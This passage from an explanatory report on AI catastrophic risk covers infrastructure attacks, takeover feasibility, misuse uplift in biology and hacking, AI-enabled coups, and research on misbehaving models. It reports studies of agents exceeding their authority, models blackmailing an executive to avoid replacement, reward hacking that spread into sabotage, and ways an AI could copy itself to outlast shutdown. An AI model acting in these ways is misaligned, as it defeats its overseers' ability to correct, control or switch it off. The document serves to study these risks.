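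The sceptics' best point is that scouting a system falls short of disrupting it. There is no public evidence that AI has caused a major power or water failure, and operators can often recover from local failures. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside Ukrainian electricity companies' networks cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within hours, largely by driving to substations and working the switches by hand.

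Catastrophic harm would require many sites to fail together or stay down for a long time, so that failures spread to the hospitals, pumps and telephones that depend on them. Repair crews can restart one town's pumps by hand, but there are too few crews to do this in a thousand towns at once. So far, the work needed to study each plant has helped to prevent harm on that scale. If a skilled team needs two months per plant, ten teams can prepare attacks on 60 plants in a year. If AI cut the work to two days, the same teams could prepare attacks on about 1,800. Nobody has shown that AI can speed up the work this much, and the mixed results on "Cooling Tower" suggest that it could not do so reliably in mid-2026. A sharp fall in the time needed to adapt an attack from one plant to another would be a more worrying sign than another successful break-in at a single plant.

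## Could an AI system take control of infrastructure for itself?

An AI system is software, so it stops when the computers it runs on lose power, overheat or wear out. People maintain those computers by repairing power lines, replacing failed chips and cooling pumps, and manufacturing spare parts. Outperforming people at a task, as chess programs do, does not prevent them from unplugging the system. Anyone arguing that AI could take over against human opposition therefore has to explain how the system would keep its electricity and hardware after people decided to cut them off.

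An AI system is easy to unplug only if people know where it is running. A model that got hold of its own files could run copies on servers it had broken into or rented. People could shut down every data centre that might contain a copy, but hospitals, banks and the engineers looking for the copies use those data centres too.

### Disrupting, holding hostage and running

"Taking control of infrastructure" can mean three things, and each is harder than the one before. A regional power grid is a useful example.

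To disrupt the grid, an AI system has to gain access and cause one failure. Losing that access an hour later would not undo the damage.

To hold the grid hostage, an AI system would have to keep its access while engineers search for it, and people would have to believe its threats. Suppose the engineers have a 5% chance each day of finding and removing it. It then has about a 21% chance of lasting 30 days, and less than one chance in 100 million of lasting a year. Those odds would be much better if it had copies at other sites that could break back in. But engineers can also disconnect the computers and work the switches by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. And if the AI carried out its threat, any of its copies that relied on the same grid would lose power once their backup generators ran out of fuel.

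Software already does much of the balancing of electricity supply and demand. To run the grid without people, an AI system would also have to do all the physical work, including clearing fallen trees, fuelling power stations, replacing burnt-out transformers and manufacturing new ones. No AI system has come close to doing all this.

An AI system could avoid the hardest task, running infrastructure without people, by keeping workers in their jobs. It might pay them, threaten them or deceive them about who their employer was. Such a takeover would last only as long as people kept cooperating, so persuasion could matter as much as engineering. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists persistence and people's capacity to recover among the factors that determine how severe an AI disaster would be. A week-long blackout would be terrible, but people could recover from it because the repair crews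 and factories would survive.

### Criticality, access and permissions

How much control an AI system could take depends partly on where people deploy it. The table compares two invented cases by the three features that Bengio and colleagues use to describe a deployment: criticality, access and permissions.

| | Customer-service chatbot for a shop | Agent that administers cloud servers |
|---|---|---|
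| Criticality | Low: a failure annoys customers and costs some refunds | High if hospitals or utilities rent the servers |
| Access | Order records and help pages | Many customers' machines, and perhaps their backups |
| Permissions | Answer questions and refund small sums | Start, copy, change and delete servers |

A misaligned model could do little as a chatbot beyond giving bad answers and improper refunds, but if the same model administered a cloud system, it would already have spare computers and the authority to start programs on them, which is much of what it would need to survive a shutdown.

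*The Missing Boundary* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on how an AI agent's setting affects its behaviour. The researchers gave agents legitimate tasks, with no malicious instructions, that they could finish without breaking any rules. Partway through, a forbidden action became available. The rate at which agents overstepped their authority rose from 0% to 55% when their constraints had degraded and they were also able to carry out the forbidden action. Pressure to reach the goal had only a secondary effect.

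In a further experiment, the researchers kept both of these risky conditions in place and varied the job. Agents overstepped in 88% of attempts at recovering a cloud system and 48% of attempts at handling a customer refund. The samples were small, with plausible ranges of 70% to 96% and 30% to 67%. More powerful jobs did not always bring out worse behaviour. Granting people access to computer systems is also a powerful job, but agents overstepped in only 20% of attempts at it. The paper calls all of this "loss of control", meaning that an agent exceeded its authority during one task, which is much milder than what Bengio and colleagues mean by the term.

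These results suggest a fairly simple precaution, which is to restrict an agent's access rather than rely on instructions alone. If a company tells an agent not to delete backups but gives it a password that allows it to, the company is relying on the agent to obey. A password that doesn't allow the agent to delete backups is safer. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends that developers first decide whether a setting is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems, then limit the agent's tools and permissions. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, it recommends rejecting AI whatever the benefits.

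Limits on permissions work less well against a system that can find ways to bypass them. A capable agent with modest permissions could use a flaw like the one in the AI Security Institute's platform to gain much wider access than its owner intended.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The collapse of society did not count as extinction if some people survived.

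They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove this with three scenarios.

The first was nuclear war, and the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. It concluded that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

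The second was disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team nevertheless thought that engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they reached. The main obstacle would be communities that had isolated themselves, which AI would have to find and kill after society had collapsed. By then, according to the full study as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The team could not rule out extinction in this scenario or determine whether it was likely.

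The third was deliberate heating of the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. The team called heating with these gases "a true extinction threat" and said it could disprove their hypothesis. But they found it unclear what AI would contribute, and somebody would have to hide enormous production of the gases from international monitors.

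Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed in any of the scenarios:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

A system that lacked any one of the four would fail. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

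The findings are more mixed than Vermeer's sceptical article might suggest. The hypothesis held up for nuclear war, remained undecided for disease and may have failed for the industrial gases. The team mostly examined the scenarios one at a time, although it acknowledges that an attacker could combine them and that a small group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. Failing to find a workable scenario is also weak evidence that none exists, particularly if the attacker is assumed to be cleverer than the people looking.

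The first requirement is also open to question. RAND is surely right that nobody would make a worldwide plague by accident, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to destroy humanity as a side effect of using the planet for something else. It would not need extinction as an objective, though it would need to control far more industry than any AI system does today.

Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone. Vermeer does not conclude that people should stop developing AI.

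### Does a takeover have to kill everyone?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argued that RAND had tested the wrong thing, because conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The Observatory argued that an AI system that gained lasting control over people could later cause their extinction by any method and at any speed. In a discussion below the reply, it added that there would be "no hurry", since the AI would have billions of years.

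The reply is right that extinction is too narrow a test. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe also includes permanent tyranny, to which RAND's calculations about warheads and ash are irrelevant. The reply also weakens RAND's fourth requirement. An AI system that ruled living people could make them maintain its power stations, so it would not at first have to survive without human help.

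The Observatory's argument is less convincing about how AI would gain control. When a reader asked for a concrete example of a strategy, the Observatory replied in general terms that AI could manipulate the media, steal money and hire people. The Dutch surrendered in 1940 to a German army that could put soldiers on their streets. The occupation then relied on Dutch officials, railway workers and police, and ended after five years when other armies arrived. An AI system that ruled the whole world would face no outside army, but it would still depend on workers who could strike or sabotage the machines. The claim that its control would be "lasting" therefore needs an argument, and unlimited time would help an AI system only if it already had control.

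RAND and the Observatory disagree less than their titles imply. RAND showed that killing everyone would be very hard, while the Observatory showed that a permanent loss of control would be catastrophic even if it didn't kill everyone. Neither showed that AI could keep power against people determined to take it back.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a much more specific prediction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that follow an attacker's orders. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the figure to grow if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

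Amodei's warning is conditional on a swarm of AI agents being as misaligned as the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, but more capable. He is also concerned that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. His window of 6 to 12 months runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the prediction is right.

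Several security specialists interviewed for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) doubted the CEO's claim. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless disasters if they don't have to show how one step leads to the next. Sabin points out that the OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers turned off, which makes them a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary use.

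Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argued that defenders have a way to restrain a swarm of AI agents that they have never had with a botnet. An ordinary botnet costs its owner very little because the hijacked devices do the work. A swarm of AI agents also needs models and computing power. The company behind a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and even with an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the computers.

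The cost of computing limits what rogue AI systems could do, but the limit may be fairly loose. The AI Security Institute estimated that one full attempt at a simulated attack with an open-weight model would cost $46, so a million attempts would cost $46 million. A government could afford that. A group of rogue AI systems would have to steal the money or the computing time, and the owners of the large data centres best suited to running the models check their bills and might notice the theft.

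Other specialists thought Amodei was broadly right about the danger. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage, and that compromising a few widely used software suppliers would be enough to have a global effect. His account is probably a better way to think about the warning, because a swarm would not need to control "the entire internet" to do the damage Amodei describes.

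Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would far exceed California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, but would be less than 1% of the world's annual economic output. The disruption would be huge, perhaps with some hostage-taking, but the swarm would still depend on people to keep the internet working.

### A slower pace

Amodei wants to slow the improvement of AI models without halting it. The September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong.

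On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that anyone would need to run a copy. No incident had prompted the decision.

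Protecting the weights helps prevent takeover because a model that cannot copy its own files out of the company's computers is much easier to switch off. But six weeks is a short time, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so the group wants an immediate pause in AI research and an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

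### What robots and automated data centres change

Capable robots would make RAND's fourth requirement easier to meet, because an AI system could use them for repairs that now need people. In a later RAND paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could one day put millions of robots under the control of an enemy, such as a hostile state or a misaligned AI system.

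Robots could also make people worse at recovering. If robots take over most repair work, too few people will know how to do it when nobody trusts the robots. The paper still predicts that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings. It recommends strict security standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities. It also recommends favouring specialised machines, because a hijacked robot that can only stack boxes is of little use for repairing a power station.

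An AI system that could run a data centre without people would still depend on people elsewhere, in power stations, gas fields, mines and chip factories. It would become independent only when those places could run without people too. Until then, if people stopped working, the electricity would probably fail long before the chips did. Even if one in ten of the working chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, about a third would still work after ten years. Companies may eventually automate much of the work these people do for ordinary commercial reasons, and an AI system could then take over an economy that it could not have built itself.

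Governments may also find it hard to switch such machines off. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former American officials. In the exercise's scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the participants learn that AI agents carried it out, have spread around the world and are taking control of factories.

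The exercise provides some evidence of how prepared a government would be, but none about whether AI could do this, because the researchers wrote the agents' success into the story. Participants wanted to confront China if it was responsible, but to cooperate with it quickly if the attacker was a rogue AI, and they could not do both. In all four runs, they questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown and asked for ways to turn off only the riskiest machines. Some wanted shutdown switches built physically into the equipment, since an attacker that controls a robot's software may also control a software switch.

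## What harm could people do with AI on purpose?

AI can be dangerous even without goals of its own if it helps people who want to do harm. A serious attack usually takes skill, time and several people, and most would-be attackers lack at least one of these. AI can supply some of the skill, shorten the work and replace some of the people. More people can then attempt an attack, and each attempt may be more likely to succeed.

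Unlike the argument about superintelligence, this one doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or misaligned goals, since the AI may be doing exactly what its user asked. But it does assume that lack of ability is the main thing stopping many potential attackers. AI helps much less if the main obstacle is lack of interest, fear of prison or trouble obtaining materials.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more attackers can achieve with AI than they could without it, using books, search engines and help from friends. For example, a chatbot that repeats a dangerous fact from an encyclopaedia gives no uplift to someone who already owns that encyclopaedia.

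Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack without AI, each with a 1% chance of success, so that one succeeds on average. Now suppose AI raises the chance to 2% and makes the attack look easy enough for 300 people to try. On average, six succeed, and the chance of at least one success in a year rises from about 63% to 99.8%. Researchers who run an experiment comparing people with and without AI can measure the doubled success rate but not the extra 200 attempts, because they decide how many people take part.

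The extra attempts may also matter less than this suggests. If the 200 newcomers are less competent and succeed only 0.5% of the time even with AI, there are three successes on average instead of six. And few people want to kill thousands of strangers, so an easier method may not lead to many more attempts.

### Novices in the laboratory

Most research on uplift concerns biological weapons, because a disease can spread far beyond where someone releases it. AI models do very well on written biology tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat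 experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether these abilities carry over to a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the biology.

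Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hindered them.

The trial is weaker evidence against uplift than those figures suggest. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers later pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The results make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for novices, but a modest benefit is quite possible.

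Several things might explain why a model that beats virologists in a test helps a beginner so little. Experts wrote the test questions, and they knew which details to include. A beginner may not realise that anything has gone wrong, and so never mention the problem to the model. Some skills are also hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

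Researchers call such skills "tacit knowledge", and sceptics often cite them as a lasting barrier to biological weapons. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice from the models also contributed to participants' failures. They studied the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task, in which people chose materials and a method before doing the practical work. In the original analysis, 12 of the 56 people with AI who requested the right materials succeeded (21%). The new analysis found that only 29 of the 56 had used a combination that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%. That may overstate how easy the practical work was, since people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest. But it does show that the models' mistakes were part of the barrier, and 2026 models no longer make several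 of them. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore have a different result.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that tacit knowledge covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but may need years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. The three authors think biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' inexperience. The Active Site trial supports this view only in part. More than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, more than the researchers had expected, but the other two core tasks were harder than expected. A determined attacker could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks, but would also have to find the materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided.

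Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Many people have this training. The review cites an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

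Other studies test only the planning stage, which is cheaper and safer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some AI-assisted plans scored at the level expected of plans made with expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. Carrying out even a good plan would still be difficult, particularly for someone who has never done any of the steps.

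Even if AI made novices much more successful in the laboratory, the overall danger might rise by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future version of the Active Site trial that found AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase makes sense because novices are only one possible source of an outbreak, and they lack more than laboratory skill.

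### Why companies added safeguards

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. According to Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so its safeguards mostly blocked information that might help novices recreate known weapons. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. It therefore released the newer ones, most notably Claude Fable 5, with restrictions on a much wider range of biology.

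The companies added the safeguards because they could not prove that their models were safe, so the safeguards are not evidence that anyone has used AI to make a weapon. Caution is reasonable when a mistake could start a pandemic, but it can also hinder medical research, because the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons.

Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used its models for research that could support weapons development, though it does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but knowing which gene weakens a virus can also help someone preserve or strengthen it. Another researcher worked on molecules from venoms that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Filters cannot reliably detect why someone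 made a request. Blocking all such work would obstruct useful medicine, but allowing it could help a weapons programme.

Anthropic concludes that companies should offer their models' most advanced biological abilities only to users they have vetted. That seems better than a blunt filter, although students and small laboratories without the backing of a well-known institution may find it harder to qualify.

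### Espionage, fraud and surveillance

The evidence is more direct for computer crime, because attackers already use AI for it and don't need a laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

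Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, often spending only a few minutes on this after Claude had worked for hours. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. They relied mainly on standard hacking tools, which suggests that AI saved them labour more than it gave them new abilities.

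Ten months later, in September 2026, Anthropic reported that individuals were running campaigns of a kind it had previously associated with states. The report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims in ways that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In one criminal operation, AI agents spent about 34 hours doing nearly all the work of extracting login data for more than 40 organisations.

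AI can also replace people who are cheap to hire but hard to hire in large numbers. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps with over 4,700 AI characters, which talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. At one message a minute for eight hours a day, sending that many by hand would have taken about 350 people working every day. The company still hired real people for live video calls. Propagandists could use the same approach, since Hackenburg found in experiments that models can shift people's political views.

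These cases do not strictly measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Anthropic chose the most notable examples from the misuse it detected, and it can detect misuse only of its own models. It also sells AI for defence, so it benefits if companies worry about AI attacks. Still, Anthropic is publishing embarrassing details about its own product, and it is easier to establish how much of the work AI did than how much harm followed.

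Some projects also failed at a step that AI could not do. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance for a rocket. The group test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed.

Governments can save labour in the same way. In Mali, one person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards without a court order. A national surveillance system would once have needed a team of engineers, any of whom might have refused or told a journalist.

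### Seizing power without supporters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar extend this reasoning to whole countries in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, an attempted coup in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems and robots could do all these jobs, a leader would no longer need people's cooperation.

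The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could demand military robots that obey the commander-in-chief. If the designers train the robots to follow both the law and the leader without settling which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order. The head of an AI company could have its AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, and each generation could pass it on until it reached systems that an army had bought. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or take over other people's robots. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so the plotters would not need to control the whole army.

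An AI system could help someone stage a coup without being misaligned. A system that did exactly what one person wanted would be ideal for this, so better alignment could make a coup easier unless developers also decide whom the system should obey and when it should refuse.

Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that all this requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when they published the report. Armies would also have to replace most soldiers with robots, which would take years and be hard to hide. But AI could make a coup easier long before it replaced everyone, because a plot is easier to keep secret with fewer people involved. If each person who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of revealing it, a plot that needs 100 people has an 87% chance of leaking, while one that needs 10 has an 18% chance.

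Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that AI companies check their models for hidden loyalties and share their most advanced capabilities with several independent groups. A leader who is already powerful might remove these protections, but Forethought argues that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, and that leaders may never consider a coup if no clear opportunity arises.

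This advice conflicts with the usual response to terrorism. Restricting the most capable models to a small group means fewer people can misuse them, but it also gives that group an advantage over everyone else. Sharing them with several vetted organisations is a reasonable compromise, though it would not satisfy people who distrust all of those organisations.

### Defenders and open-weight models

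Defenders can use AI too. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage campaign, and the company argues that the abilities attackers exploit are also crucial for defence. AI helps less where defenders can't act quickly, as in biology and at old water plants. It might help to design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions while the disease spread.

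Banning people who misuse a model is one of the main defences, but developers cannot ban anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. The surveillance system in Mali ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the person who had built it. Users can also modify an open-weight model to remove its refusals. Bans on users of closed models can fail too, and one operator whom Anthropic banned in May 2026 regained access within days.

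Abilities can also spread from closed models to others through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic reports that seven Chinese laboratories have done this covertly with its models since February 2026. It also found in its own research that a distilled model can acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not transfer. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has a commercial reason to object, but distilling any other company's model would also leave its safeguards behind.

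Restrictions on closed models mostly delay misuse, because open-weight models catch up, and they are only months behind at hacking. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the newest models can find.

Before releasing a model, a developer can ask how much danger it would add to what people can already download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological attack with help from either Beam, a new model, or the open-weight Kimi K3. The people who used Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison is sensible because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But it can also lead developers to accept more and more danger over time. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the last one, each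 increase looks small, but after five releases the chance is about two and a half times as high.

Open-weight models have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, outside researchers can examine how it works, and wide access makes it harder for a few people to monopolise AI. If these models are to stay available, some of the protection against misuse has to come from outside the models. For example, a supplier that checks who is buying dangerous biological materials can stop an attacker whichever model the attacker used.

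## Do AI systems themselves act maliciously?

When a person uses AI to commit fraud, investigators can look for a motive. When an AI agent breaks into a company's servers and nobody asked it to, it is less clear what a motive would be. People call such behaviour "malicious", but the word covers three quite different things:

- Malice. The system seeks harm for its own sake, as a vandal does.
- Indifference. The system seeks something else, and harm to others does not count against its plan. A driver who parks across a fire exit to save a short walk has nothing against the people inside.
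- Imitation. The system does what a harmful character would do, because its situation resembles a story with such a character in it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty of fiction about treacherous machines.

Indifference, malice and imitation may all lead an AI system to cause the same harm. But the system should respond differently to a change in circumstances depending on which of them explains its behavior, so researchers can test for them without knowing what it feels, if it feels anything. Suppose an agent deletes a company's backups while clearing space on a full disk. With a bigger disk, an indifferent agent would have no reason to delete them, but a malicious one would delete them anyway. An agent that was imitating a saboteur might stop if its instructions read less like fiction. The test could miss a malicious system that was clever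 enough to behave well whenever anyone was checking.

### Poor proxies and wrong lessons

Indifference can come from ordinary mistakes in training, such as rewarding a poor stand-in for what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by going in circles and collecting the same targets repeatedly, without ever finishing the course. It did this because the targets earned rewards, and circling earned more than winning the race.

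The agent that ignored a coin after it was moved had a different problem, because its reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which used a video game. In training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward as getting the coin, and the agent had no way to learn which one mattered. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, but moving the coin in a small share of the training levels did, because running right then sometimes failed.

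The agent didn't learn to do harm in either game. It learned a slightly wrong goal and pursued it competently. That kind of mistake could matter far more on a company's servers than in a game. Like most goals, a wrong goal can also give a system a reason to avoid being shut down.

### Blackmail in an imaginary company

The best-known laboratory test of harmful behaviour by AI agents is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic. They had 16 models from several developers manage a fictional company's email and gave each a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model could read in the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it with a system that had different priorities, but nobody suggested that it use this information.

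Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, blackmail almost disappeared, so the models weren't doing it for its own sake. They often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but was the best way to prevent the replacement. Direct instructions against such behaviour made blackmail less frequent but did not eliminate it.

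All this suggests that the system was indifferent, or at least that it put its goal ahead of a scruple. But the scenario also reads like a film script, in which a secret, a deadline and a single person to threaten make a threat the obvious next scene. A system trained to continue text might write that scene without having any lasting aim of its own. The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately closed off other options and knew of no such behaviour in real use.

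In one version of the experiment, the researchers asked the model to first consider whether it was in a test. Opus 4 then blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. A model that was only playing a part would have had no obvious reason to behave better after concluding that it was in a test. However, the researchers did not choose which runs fell into which group, so whatever made the situation seem real in some runs may also have made blackmail seem more fitting.

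### How one bad habit spreads

A different line of research provides stronger evidence for imitation. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did. It said that AI should enslave people, gave dangerous advice and chose Nazi leaders as dinner guests, although the training examples contained nothing about these subjects. The rate was considerably lower on a broader set of questions. The researchers reported a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 in an extended version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026.

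The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. That copy almost never gave misaligned answers. The code was the same, so the difference must have come from what it implied about its writer, who was helping a teacher in one case and sabotaging a trusting customer in the other. On this interpretation, training on the original requests made the model more likely to write as a treacherous character would, and such a character would have bad opinions on other subjects too.

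In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this inside a model. A pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters grew stronger after the harmful training. The damage was easy to repair once noticed, because further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour.

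Reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend, can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real programming tasks. After learning to cheat, the model also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared.

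An AI agent with a working password can commit real sabotage even if it is only imitating a saboteur. If imitation is the cause, though, developers can change the training so that the system learns to imitate a different character, a remedy that might not work against malice.

### The incidents of 2026

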